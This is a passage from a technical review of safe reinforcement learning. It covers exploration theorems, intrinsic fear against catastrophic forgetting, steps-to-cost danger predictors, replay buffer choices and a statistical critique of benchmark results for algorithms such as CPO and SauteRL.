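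The agent also needs a reason to believe that advice carries over between situations. Writing $\pi^m$ for the mentor's policy, Plaut and colleagues assume that for some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$
\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\bigr|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .
$$

In words, the mentor's action for a similar situation is almost as safe as the mentor's action for this one.

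Even this is not enough in general. Their first theorem shows that if the share of steps an algorithm spends asking tends to 0, its worst-case expected regret tends to 1 as $T$ grows. In that case, it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action. The agent can ask about only a few sections and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but there are so many that the risks add up.

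The second theorem adds the requirement that the agent know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. The class can meet this requirement by having a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a measure of how many patterns of actions it can produce. A finite *VC dimension*, which is a less demanding requirement, also suffices if the inputs cannot concentrate too heavily on a few points. In either case, an algorithm that asks the mentor at random intervals and whenever a situation looks unfamiliar has an expected regret that tends to 0, as does the share of steps it spends asking.

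This guarantee becomes very weak when the input contains many numbers. For an input of $n$ numbers, the bound on how many questions the agent asks in $T$ steps grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, apart from other factors. In a million steps, this is 100,000 questions for one number and about 986,000 for the 240 values of the car's laser-like scan, so the bound would allow the car's agent to ask at almost every step. An agent might need far fewer questions in practice, or find a way to describe its situation with fewer numbers, but the theorem does not guarantee either for a given car.

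Plaut and colleagues call the problem hopeless for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, because any untried action could be wonderful or disastrous. An agent without prior safety information is in this position, so it can avoid its first failures only by luck. Their model also doesn't cover the part of the driving problem where an agent must earn reward in a world with irreversible actions and only one attempt. They posed that case as an open problem.

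### What prior information buys

Cohen and colleagues respond to their own theorem with Mentee, an agent that leaves all exploration to a mentor. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring to it. The mentor does not have to be good at the task, but people have to trust it not to cause a disaster.

The cautious fallback policy of Wendl and colleagues has a similar role, and they prove more about what happens during training. They assume that the fallback policy meets the cost limit under every initially plausible model of the dynamics, that the true dynamics are smooth, with known bounds, and that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. With high probability, the expected cost then stays within the limit in every training episode, and the average gap to the best safe policy tends to 0. Individual failures can still occur because the limit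 applies only to the expected cost.

In a test of the method, a real remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback policy came from a simulator. Across five training runs, the car always stayed within its cost limit and ended with about twice the reward of the fallback policy. The early mistakes could happen in the simulator instead of on the car, so they damaged nothing.

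Prior information can also be too restrictive. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) tested agents in small grid worlds where stepping into lava ends the episode and only the goal gives a reward. One agent received a veto learned from agents trained in four related worlds, two of which were also among the three test worlds. The veto treated an action as unsafe if its estimated value was below the average for that state. Almost every state, even one far from lava, has such an action. The agent rarely entered lava, but it stayed near its starting point and earned no reward.

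Doan and colleagues then limited the veto to dangerous places. They trained an encoder to place safe and unsafe observations far apart, and the agent kept a memory of up to 100 unsafe ones. The veto applied only when the current observation was close to those in memory. The agent could now explore and reach the goal. It entered the lava more often than with the unrestricted veto but much less often than an ordinary deep Q-network. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each method had only three training runs, and results differed widely between runs in two of the worlds.

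A steps-to-cost model can also serve as prior information. Mani and colleagues trained one while an agent learned to press buttons among hazards, then gave it to a new agent that had to reach a goal. With the model frozen, the new agent learned faster than plain CPO and met its cost limit sooner. Its final performance was lower than with a model trained from scratch on the new task, which they attribute to the hazards being placed differently. When they let the transferred model continue learning, this disadvantage disappeared, and the agent still met the limit sooner than one that started from scratch. The transferred model still depended on the first agent's failures.

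## What goes wrong when the danger signal and the policy learn at the same time?

The steps-to-cost model learns from the states the policy visits, and the policy acts partly on the model's predictions, so a change in either affects how the other learns. As the policy improves, failures become rare in the data, and the networks can forget what they learned from them. The policy also receives different predictions for the same state whenever the model changes.

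### Crashing again to remember

An agent that stores its knowledge in a table, with one entry per state, keeps its entry for a cliff edge unchanged until it goes there again. A neural network stores everything in shared weights, so an update for one state can change its output for others. New data usually correct these side effects. But once the agent has stopped falling off the cliff, its data contain almost no falls, and nothing corrects the network if its estimate of the edge gradually becomes too favorable. The agent then goes back and falls again, a failure known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

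Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) argue in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that large penalties don't solve the problem for a deep Q-network, because a penalty stops working once the crash has left the replay buffer. Keeping all past experience only slows the forgetting, since crashes become a shrinking share of the training data. They give the example of a self-driving car that would have to hit pedestrians occasionally to remember to avoid them.

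Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this explanation on the video game Pong in *Trial without Error*. They made the bottom of the screen off limits to the agent's paddle. A person, and later a classifier that imitated the person, blocked every attempt to go there, and the agent received a penalty for each attempt. The agent mastered the game but kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. It chose its actions partly at random, so these attempts could have been accidents. To check, the researchers varied both the randomness and the learning. The table gives the number of attempts per 100 episodes.

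| Choice of action | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Always the most likely action | 7.9 | 0 |

Switching off learning reduced the agent's attempts at forbidden actions, but removing the randomness while it was still learning did not. As training continued, the agent's probability of choosing a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Saunders and colleagues take this as strong evidence of forgetting. The test shows that continued learning causes the attempts, but noisy updates might cause some of them even if the data contained plenty of failures.

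Forgetting can also follow a change in the environment. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots that lost and regained legs every million steps. Existing methods generally could not satisfy the safety constraints while also remembering how to handle earlier conditions. In the car example, the environment stays the same, and failures disappear from the data because the agent improves.

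### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues designed *intrinsic fear*, first described in 2016, to prevent this kind of forgetting. It adds a second network, the *fear model*, to a deep Q-network. The fear model estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next $k_r$ steps, where $k_r$ is the *fear radius*. As with the steps-to-cost model, the agent only needs to recognise a failure after it has happened.

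When a catastrophe occurs, the agent puts the last $k_r$ states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. If the episode was shorter than $k_r$ states, all its states go into the danger buffer. The agent never discards danger states, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. At every step, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, labeled 1, and half from the safe buffer, labeled 0.

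The fear model's output $F$ lowers the value that the Q-network learns to predict. With the discount factor written out, the new target is

$$
y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s').
$$

The *fear factor* $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the episode ends at $s'$, the target is $r-\lambda$. Lipton and colleagues start training with $\lambda$ at 0 and raise it gradually, which they found made learning more stable.

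The penalty takes effect before the agent fails. Suppose the Q-network has forgotten about the cliff and the agent drifts towards it. Within $k_r$ steps of the edge, the fear model, which still trains on the old falls, gives a high output. The targets for those steps drop, so the Q-network can learn to turn back without another fall.

When a policy receives predicted danger as an input, the predictor can forget which states are dangerous, and the policy can forget how to respond to a high danger reading after a long time without one. Training the steps-to-cost model on a permanent buffer of dangerous states would protect only the predictor.

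Sampling half and half also distorts the probabilities. Let $b$ be the share of danger states among all recorded states, and $q$ the share of visits to one particular state that led to a catastrophe within the radius. A network that fits the balanced batches perfectly learns

$$
\frac{F}{1-F}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-b}{b}.
$$

If $b$ is 1%, a state with a 1% risk gets an output of 0.5. If the agent then improves and $b$ falls to 0.1%, the output for a state that still has a 1% risk rises to 0.91. When the output is used as a penalty, this has much the same effect as increasing $\lambda$ during training. When it is used as a policy input, the same number stands for different risks at different times. The designer could correct for this, since the number of states in each buffer is known.

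### How much reward does fear cost?

Theorem 1 of Lipton and colleagues limits how much worse the penalty can make the agent at its task. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the best policy $\pi^*$ is in danger states with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward per step without the penalty, and $\tilde\pi$ the best policy with the penalty. Then

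$$
\eta(\pi^*)\;\ge\;\eta(\tilde\pi)\;\ge\;\eta(\pi^*)-\lambda\varepsilon .
$$

This follows because $\pi^*$ would lose at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ to penalties, and $\tilde\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ when penalties are included. Removing the penalties cannot lower the average reward of $\tilde\pi$.

If danger states occur 1% of the time ($\varepsilon$ = 1%) and the fear factor is 0.5, the agent loses at most 0.005 in reward per step. With a fear factor of 40, which Lipton and colleagues use in one experiment, the theorem guarantees nothing once $\varepsilon$ reaches 2.5%, because the bound on the loss is then as large as the highest possible reward.

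The assumption that the best policy rarely enters danger states is hard to meet in traffic. Lipton and colleagues define a danger state by the smallest number of steps in which a catastrophe is reachable. By this definition, even an excellent driver is in danger most of the time, since one sharp turn of the wheel could cause a collision within a second or two. The trained fear model treats fewer states as dangerous because it learns from what the agent did before its actual crashes. But if the car often crashed in a narrow gap early in training, those states stay in the danger buffer, and the fear model may still penalize the car for using the gap after it has learned to do so safely.

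Theorem 2 deals with errors in the fear model. Suppose the model learns from $N$ samples, and let $D$ be its VC dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern of labels it can fit. If the agent plans with the task's own discount factor, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average loss in return compared with a perfect fear model is at most of the order of

$$
\lambda\,\frac{D+\log(1/\delta)}{N}.
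$$

Ten times as many samples therefore reduce the bound to about a tenth. The full theorem also allows a smaller discount factor for planning. This reduces the effect of errors in the fear model, but it adds a loss because the agent gives less weight to distant rewards.

The proof bounds the classification error by $3200\,(D+\log(1/\delta))/N$. With a VC dimension of $D = 1{,}000$, this bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until the model has more than 3.2 million samples.

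The theorem also assumes that the samples come from the states that the resulting policy visits, while in practice they come from earlier policies. An extension in the appendix accounts for this with the additional term

$$
\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}\int\bigl|\omega_{t+1}(s)-\omega_t(s)\bigr|\,ds ,
$$

where $\omega_t(s)$ describes how often the agent visits state $s$ after update $t$. The integral is 0 if the agent's behaviour stays the same and 2 if it visits entirely different states. With a planning discount factor $\gamma_{\text{plan}}$ of 0.99, the fraction equals $100\lambda$, so even small changes in behaviour weaken the guarantee, and more samples do not help. Lipton and colleagues expect the term to shrink as successive fear models become more alike. It is large when a policy suddenly changes its behaviour, which is when forgetting does the most harm.

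Neither version matches the algorithm exactly, because half of each training batch comes from the danger buffer no matter how rarely the agent now visits dangerous states. The theorems limit the loss the penalty can cause, but they do not prove that permanent buffers prevent forgetting.

### A hill, a pole and three Atari games

Lipton and colleagues built a small game, *Adventure Seeker*, to demonstrate forgetting. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step equals the position, so standing higher earns more reward, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the episode ends. Under a good policy, the player climbs to a certain height and then turns back.

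A plain deep Q-network soon learned the task, but with continued training it ended up always moving right, which takes a player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 steps. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs, using a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40.

In *Cart-Pole*, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and it fails if the pole falls or the cart runs off the screen. The plain network settled at a constant failure rate. With intrinsic fear and a radius of 5, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed many times. In the bad runs, the fear model signaled danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, its outputs were often between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that these intermediate values provided a more useful signal. When they raised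 the radius to 20, the agents did far better than the plain network.

A memory of past failures is of little use if the warning comes too late. The steps-to-cost model predicts further ahead, with a horizon of 40 or 80 steps.

The Atari experiments covered three games and counted every lost life as a catastrophe, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In Asteroids, where a ship shoots rocks and must avoid colliding with them, intrinsic fear increased the reward and reduced the number of lives lost. In Seaquest, where a diver shoots fish and has to surface for air, it also increased the reward, but the agent lost lives about as often as it did without intrinsic fear. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way to trade lives for points. A penalty can't prevent this if the extra points outweigh it.

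The largest gain came in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. The plain network scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved quickly. Because the plain network never learned to cross the road, it had no skill to forget. The result therefore shows that a danger penalty can speed up learning, which is a different benefit from preventing forgetting.

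Intrinsic fear changes several things at once, so the experiments do not show how much the permanent memory contributes. Memory alone was not enough in one test, where Lipton and colleagues trained a plain deep Q-network on catastrophes more often and it did no better. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes a similar attempt with an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps. Some new episodes began from the starting states of episodes that had ended badly. The agent became more cautious, but its average reward did not improve.

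### An input that keeps changing

The second problem is that each network keeps adapting to an earlier version of the other, which can happen even if neither forgets anything. Suppose the policy has learned to drive at 30 kilometres per hour when the predicted danger is 0.3, and at 50 when it is 0.1. An update then lowers the predictor's estimate for one bend from 0.3 to 0.1. The car now takes the bend at 50, although the road and the policy's weights haven't changed. If it crashes, the estimate rises again, but by then the policy may have learned to slow down at 0.1 and, as a result, drive too slowly at 0.3.

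The changing input also weakens a safeguard in algorithms such as CPO, which limit how far each update can move the policy. The limit applies to changes in the policy's weights, so a change in the predictor can alter the car's behaviour without counting towards the limit.

Outside safety research, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of a changing input in *For SALE*. They gave simulated robots extra features from a network that learns to predict the next state. Because "inconsistent input can cause instability", they kept these features fixed for 250 steps at a time. When they let the features change at every step instead, the average score of a one-legged hopper fell from 3,361 to 2,262. The scores of four other robots changed by less than 7%, so the severity of the problem can vary widely between tasks.

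In another test, Fujimoto and colleagues trained the features on a target that depended on the policy's next action as well as on the next state. Average scores fell for all five robots, for example from 7,381 to 5,657 for a humanoid. They conclude that a training signal based on a changing policy can harm learning. Steps-to-cost labels are also based on a changing policy, because the number of steps to the next crash depends on how the agent drives. The steps-to-cost model's buffer mixes data from past policies, which probably softens the effect.

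Keeping learned features fixed between updates is still common. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refreshes the features and the learning targets together at regular intervals, and *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) does so every 250 steps.

### Slow updates and a second copy

Mani and colleagues update the steps-to-cost model at different intervals for on-policy and off-policy algorithms. An on-policy algorithm keeps its policy fixed while it collects a batch of data. They found learning fairly stable in this case, and they update the model every 100 steps, which is more often than they update the policy. The off-policy algorithms they tested change the policy at every step, and frequent model updates made training unstable. For these, they update the model only every 20,000 steps, so the policy's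 input for a given state stays the same between updates.

They compare this to the *target network* of a deep Q-network. A deep Q-network agent learns from its own estimates of future reward, which it computes with an older copy of the network so that the target does not change at every update. The slow schedule applies the same idea to the policy's input.

Mani and colleagues also use different learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the predictor's weights. The rate is $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$ with on-policy algorithms and $10^{-3}$ with off-policy ones. Divided by the update interval, these rates come to between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ per step for on-policy algorithms and $5\times10^{-8}$ for off-policy ones. If every update makes the same number of adjustments, the two predictors learn at a similar average speed. The on-policy input changes a little at a time, while the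 off-policy input changes by a larger amount every 20,000 steps and stays fixed in between.

The long interval between updates delays new information. In a run of two million steps, the predictor changes only about 100 times. If its first update comes after 20,000 steps, the policy relies on an untrained network's output for its first 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, when the policy probably fails most often. Mani and colleagues do not report results for other intervals, so it's unclear how much of this delay is necessary.

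The danger input cannot explain some of the other difficulties in the experiments. Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO), an off-policy algorithm, was unstable in its original form on two tasks, the hand that turns a pen and the four-legged "ant". A limited search for better settings did not fix this. The paper reports CVPO's results only for two navigation tasks, so it remains unclear how the slow schedule would work with CVPO on the pen and ant tasks. On the driving task, the original on-policy algorithms became stable only when the limit on how far each update could move the policy was greatly reduced.

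Keswani and Bhattacharyya keep two copies of the steps-to-cost model. One copy learns after every driving scenario. The other supplies the policy's input during policy updates, and the algorithm periodically overwrites it with the weights of the first:

```
after each scenario:
    label the states and add them to the buffer
    train the predictor on a batch from the buffer
    from time to time: copy = predictor
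    for each policy update:
        input = state joined with copy(state)
        update the policy on this input
```

If the policy uses a periodically refreshed copy of the predictor, the predictor itself can learn from a crash at once without disturbing the policy. The policy doesn't get the update until the next refresh, and a longer wait generally means a larger jump in the danger signal. The car should also use the copy while it drives, or the policy will act on one set of danger estimates and learn from another.

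Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested only on-policy algorithms, for which Mani and colleagues found the problem milder, and they report no run without the second copy. Their results therefore do not show whether the second copy made a difference.

### Keep every failure, or only recent ones?

The choice of buffer determines how long the predictor keeps learning from an old crash. Suppose an agent crashes 100 times in its first 100,000 steps and never again. Each crash gives 40 danger labels, and the predictor trains on batches of 512 states. The table shows how many danger labels an average batch contains.

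| Buffer | After 100,000 steps | After 1 million | After 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 500,000 steps | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All steps | 20 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Separate danger buffer, half of each batch | 256 | 256 | 256 |

Mani and colleagues discard the oldest data first, as in the top row. Keswani and Bhattacharyya describe a buffer that covers the "entire history" of safety-relevant experience, which is closer to the middle row. Their buffer keeps every crash, but the predictor trains on old crashes less and less often.

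Intrinsic fear corresponds to the bottom row, and later work has made similar choices. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) splits the replay buffer into safe and unsafe parts and samples the unsafe part more heavily to counter forgetting. Ju and colleagues draw a fixed share of each batch from a buffer of unsafe examples, which they describe as a long-term memory of rare failures. They expect this to prevent missed dangers and help keep the predictor's probabilities accurate. It should help with missed dangers, but it distorts the probabilities, as half-and-half sampling does, unless the designer corrects for it.

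A permanent danger buffer keeps data from policies the agent no longer follows, which inflates the estimated risk, as the full record of drives did at the junction. The predictor may then still predict high risk at a place the car has learned to handle, which encourages the excessive caution that the danger input is supposed to prevent.

A buffer that discards its oldest data first keeps its contents close to the current policy's behavior, but it can lose rare failures. If a certain kind of crash happens once in 2,000 drives and the buffer holds 1,000 drives, it contains no example of that crash about 61% of the time. The predictor then has only similar crashes to learn from.

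Srinivasan and colleagues train their safety critic on even less past data, using only a few trajectories from the latest policy. During practice, the agent picks actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, so the data keep covering the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. Because the agent keeps returning to risky situations, the critic's training depends less on records of old failures. Taking these risks is suitable in their practice environment but not on a real road.

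A method can also compromise between keeping all its data and discarding the oldest. *Self-ReSET* (2026), which teaches language models to recover from unsafe reasoning, stores only the openings of reasoning that went wrong. When the buffer is full, the method discards the oldest examples, which keeps the rest close to the model's current behaviour. Because only a new failure can displace an old one, a car with this kind of buffer would keep records of its most recent crashes indefinitely once it stopped crashing. While it was still crashing, however, frequent kinds of crash could displace rare ones.

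An agent can also keep old data but train on new data more often. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) tested this with a *world model*, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. An object appeared after 500,000 steps and disappeared after 1.5 million. Emptying the buffer when the object disappeared made the network much worse at predicting situations with the object. A large buffer that gave priority to newer states preserved far more of what the network had learned. This might also work for crashes, but the experiment did not involve danger.

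Neither Lipton and colleagues nor Mani and colleagues used the same agent to compare a danger buffer that keeps failures permanently with one that discards the oldest first, and such a comparison is hard to find elsewhere. The closest is the test with CPO in which a predictor trained on data from past policies did better than one trained only on data from the current policy. That result suggests that data can be discarded too soon, but it doesn't show whether old failures should ever be discarded. A direct comparison would need long training runs, because the two buffers hold the same failures until the one that discards old data fills up.

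## Did it make agents safer and more capable in simulated benchmarks?

Mani and colleagues added the steps-to-cost model to four on-policy algorithms and tested each on four tasks. In all 16 combinations, the version with the model did better on average at its task and had fewer failures, or lower costs, during training. Some of these gains are large, but others are too small to distinguish from chance. Every agent still failed often while it learned.

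### Tasks and algorithms

In the first task, the simulated hand has to turn a pen to a target orientation without dropping it. The reward depends on how closely the pen matches that orientation. The task's documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Adroit Pen*, counts an attempt as successful when the two orientations match within a tolerance. Mani and colleagues report the return rather than the share of successes, so their figures don't show how often the hand succeeded. In the second task, SafeMetaDrive, the car often has to brake or change lanes to avoid traffic.

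The other two tasks come from the Safety Gym benchmark of Ray and colleagues. In both, a small robot can turn and move forwards or backwards. In *PointGoal1*, it has to reach a goal area that moves each time the robot arrives. The robot can drive through circular hazard zones, but each step inside one adds a cost of 1. In *PointButton1*, it has to press the highlighted button while avoiding hazard zones, the wrong buttons and some moving objects. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a route. Mani and colleagues set the cost limit at 10 per episode for both tasks.

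A smaller set of tests used three walking robots: the four-legged "ant", a one-legged hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. The robots must run as fast as possible without falling. A fall has a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0.1, the same as for the hand.

The four on-policy algorithms are CPO, TRPO-PID, SauteRL and CRPO. CRPO alternates between updates that increase reward and updates that reduce cost. The prefix "SR-" marks a version with the steps-to-cost model, so SR-CPO is CPO with the danger input. Each result averages five training runs with different random seeds, and both networks started from random weights.

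### Results for CPO and CRPO

The table shows task performance at the end of training and the harm done during training. For the two navigation tasks, Mani and colleagues report cost per step, which the table converts to cost per episode of 1,000 steps.

| Task and measure | CPO | SR-CPO | CRPO | SR-CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand: return | 4,154 ± 1,798 | 7,176 ± 1,392 | 7,893 ± 2,576 | 8,800 ± 985 |
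| Hand: failures | 6,667 ± 363 | 4,797 ± 931 | 5,752 ± 1,146 | 4,626 ± 447 |
| Driving: success rate | 0.09 ± 0.10 | 0.47 ± 0.34 | 0.22 ± 0.24 | 0.53 ± 0.18 |
| Driving: total cost | 2,715 ± 366 | 1,997 ± 151 | 2,966 ± 732 | 2,889 ± 549 |
| PointGoal1: return | 6.25 ± 3.28 | 11.63 ± 2.28 | 7.49 ± 1.56 | 10.49 ± 4.64 |
| PointGoal1: cost per 1,000 steps | 16.1 ± 1.2 | 14.9 ± 0.3 | 15.8 ± 1.3 | 15.1 ± 0.2 |
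| PointButton1: return | 0.91 ± 0.70 | 2.21 ± 1.16 | 1.47 ± 0.68 | 3.12 ± 0.99 |
| PointButton1: cost per 1,000 steps | 16.4 ± 0.6 | 15.3 ± 0.5 | 15.8 ± 0.5 | 15.3 ± 0.2 |

With CPO, the danger input raised the hand's return by 73% and reduced dropped pens by 28%. The car's success rate rose from 9% to 47%, and its total cost fell by 26%. The gains with CRPO were mostly smaller. In the driving task, for example, the success rate more than doubled but the total cost fell by only 3%.

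Mani and colleagues do not define the figure after the ± sign. If it is the standard deviation of the five runs, CPO and SR-CPO differ significantly at the 5% level on five of the eight measures, using a Welch t-test, which compares two averages with unequal spreads. The exceptions are driving success, the cost in PointGoal1 and the return in PointButton1. The increase in driving success is the most striking gain in the table but one of the least certain, with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.80. For CRPO, only the higher return in PointButton1 is significant. If the figure is instead the standard error of the average, none of the 16 differences is significant.

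Task performance improved in all 16 combinations of algorithm and task, which is stronger evidence than most of the single comparisons. If the danger input had no effect on task performance, each combination would be about equally likely to improve or get worse, and the chance of all 16 improving would be 1 in 65,536. However, Mani and colleagues tuned the steps-to-cost model's batch size and update interval for these experiments, while for the original algorithms they mostly used published settings, though they adjusted these for driving. The extra tuning probably favoured the SR versions somewhat.

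### Thousands of dropped pens

Even the best agent on the hand task, SR-CRPO, dropped the pen 4,626 times in training. With a real robot hand, someone would have had to pick the pen up each time. SR-CPO had the lowest total cost in the driving task, but it still accumulated a cost of about 2,000 from collisions and succeeded on fewer than half of its drives.

How much these totals matter depends on the number of episodes. SR-CPO's 4,797 drops would have to be spread over at least 47,970 episodes to stay within the limit of 0.1 drops per episode on average. But someone training a real robot has to deal with the consequences of every failure, even those within the limit.

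In the navigation tasks, the limit of 10 allows a more direct comparison. Ray and colleagues point out that the average training episode met the limit if the cost rate times the episode length is at most 10. By this test, none of the eight agents, with or without the danger input, met the limit in either task, and SR-CPO exceeded it by about half.

The finished policies could still be within the limit. If an agent's episodes cost 40 on average for the first fifth of training and 10 after that, its overall average is 16, but its final policy is exactly at the limit of 10. An agent that stays at 16 throughout has the same average but ends above the limit. Mani and colleagues report that the SR versions came within the limit sooner, which would account for some of the reduction in cost.

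CPO may also have exceeded the limit for longer than an ideal algorithm would. Ray and colleagues found that it failed to meet its limit on virtually all the Safety Gym tasks and attributed this to errors in its approximations. They also expected on-policy algorithms without a replay buffer to have trouble reducing costs in training, because such algorithms must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. The steps-to-cost model gives CPO a memory of such events, so the improvement is consistent with their argument.

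### A weak starting point

The danger input may have helped partly because the original algorithms performed poorly. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* publishes results for much of the software that Mani and colleagues built on. After 10 million steps, its CPO agent had a return of 20.5 in PointGoal1, compared with 6.3 for Mani and colleagues' CPO agent and 11.6 for their SR-CPO agent. OmniSafe's TRPO-PID agent had a return of 19.2, compared with 3.0 for Mani and colleagues' agent without the danger input and 7.3 with it.

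OmniSafe used a cost limit of 25 instead of 10, which lets agents earn more reward. Its CPO agent slightly exceeded even that limit, with a final cost of 28.8. Mani and colleagues also changed the robot's sensors. The standard tasks provide a separate scan for each kind of object, while theirs combine all objects into one scan that shows only the nearest object in each direction. A nearby object can then hide a hazard behind it, which probably makes the task harder. The lower returns therefore don't show that the original algorithms were badly configured, but it is unknown whether the danger input would help an agent that already performs as well as OmniSafe's.

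The experiments also don't show how much of the gain depends on information about danger. Any learned features might make the task easier for the policy, as they did for the robots of Ota and colleagues. In a more recent example from safe reinforcement learning, *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) feeds a learned representation of states and actions, rather than the raw state, into the networks that estimate future reward and cost. This raised the return and lowered the cost in three control tasks, with three seeds per task, although the representation is not a danger signal.

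Adding a single failure probability to CPO's input did not help, which shows that not every extra input is useful. A better control would give the policy a second network of the same size as the steps-to-cost model, trained on the same buffer to predict something unrelated to failure, such as the next sensor readings. If SR-CPO also outperformed that agent, the information about danger would be the likely cause of its advantage.

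### SauteRL and the remaining budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, designed SauteRL's remaining-budget input to keep the agent within its limit in every episode, not just on average. Without discounting, which they also leave out in their experiments, the share $z$ of the budget that remains follows the rule

$$
z_0=1,\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t-\frac{c_t}{\beta},
$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $\beta$ is the cost limit. The agent receives its normal reward as long as $z$ is at least 0. Once $z$ is negative, a fixed penalty replaces the reward at every step.

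With a limit of 10, $z$ falls from 1 to 0.9 and then 0.8 as the robot crosses a hazard zone, so the policy can respond long before the budget is gone. In the hand task, where the limit is 0.1, $z$ stays at 1 until the pen falls and then drops straight to −9. In the driving task, it stays at 1 until the first collision, which uses up the whole budget.

The results of Mani and colleagues fit this explanation. SauteRL dropped the pen 9,100 times, more than any other algorithm, and its driving cost of 10,170 was more than three times that of the next worst. Adding the steps-to-cost model reduced the drops to 6,316 and the driving cost to 8,682, which was still about three times that of plain CPO.

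In the navigation tasks, SR-SauteRL had the lowest costs, at 10.5 per 1,000 steps in PointGoal1 and 10.4 in PointButton1. But its return in PointButton1 was −1.0. The reward there depends on progress towards the right button, so a negative return suggests that the robot achieved almost nothing. Both versions of the algorithm that OmniSafe tested also had negative returns on this task. Some of the low cost in PointButton1 may therefore come from the robot failing to do the task.

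Sootla and colleagues ran an ablation in a double-pendulum balancing task that helps separate the effect of a safety input from the effect of a penalty. With the penalty but no budget input, the agent had much lower costs but performed the task much worse, apparently because it avoided using its whole budget. With the input but no penalty, it behaved much like an agent with no safety constraint. The first result supports the idea that safety information can reduce excessive caution. The second suggests that this information doesn't make an agent safe unless something else gives it a reason to avoid costs.

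They acknowledge that their method doesn't address violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) tries to reduce those violations by changing the initial budget as training goes on, using either a feedback controller or a second learning algorithm to choose it.

### From laser scans to camera images

Mani and colleagues also trained CPO and SR-CPO in PointGoal1 with two other sensors: a depth camera, which records the distance to whatever each pixel shows, and an ordinary colour camera. Images contain far more numbers than a scan, and the agent has to work out which ones matter.

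| Sensor | Return, CPO | Return, SR-CPO | Cost per 1,000 steps, CPO | Cost per 1,000 steps, SR-CPO | Reduction in cost | Reduction as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-like scan | 6.45 | 11.63 | 16.1 | 14.9 | 7% | 20% |
| Depth camera | 3.78 | 9.44 | 19.1 | 16.6 | 13% | 27% |
| Colour camera | 2.54 | 8.13 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 15% | 30% |

The printed percentages are about twice as large as the reductions in the cost rate that they accompany, or more. They match the reduction in the *excess* over the limit. With the laser-like scan, for example, CPO exceeded the limit of 10 by 6.1 and SR-CPO by 4.9, which is 20% less. This is a legitimate measure, but the paper labels it as the change in the cost rate. Ray and colleagues chose the cost rate precisely because it counts all costs, including those within the limit, since equal total costs usually mean equal risk. (There is also a small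 discrepancy in the return of CPO with the scan, which is 6.45 here and 6.25 in the main results.)

Mani and colleagues conclude that the danger input becomes more important as the sensor data become more complex. The percentage gains in return support this, at about 80% with the scan and about 220% with the colour camera. But the absolute gain was almost the same for all three sensors, at 5.2, 5.7 and 5.6 points. The percentage grows mainly because plain CPO does much worse with images.

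The absolute reduction in cost grew from 1.2 to 2.5 and then 3.0. But with the colour camera, the spreads were 3.3 for CPO and 3.7 for SR-CPO, both larger than the difference between the two averages. The evidence is stronger that the input still improved performance when the agents used images. SR-CPO with a colour camera had a higher return than plain CPO with a scan, though its cost was slightly higher.

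### Other algorithms, stricter settings and walking robots

Mani and colleagues also tested the danger input with two off-policy methods, CVPO and the conservative safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, on the two navigation tasks. The danger input made both methods learn faster, and within 2 million steps they performed about as well as SR-CPO or better.

CVPO also did better than on-policy algorithms in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), which compared methods after 5 million steps on similar tasks, so the choice of algorithm may matter as much as the danger input. The comparison included SafeDreamer, which uses a learned model of the environment and aims for almost no violations. SafeDreamer stagnated on two tasks with more complex robots, although algorithms without such a model learned them. Mani and colleagues did not test the danger input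 against methods that learn such a model.

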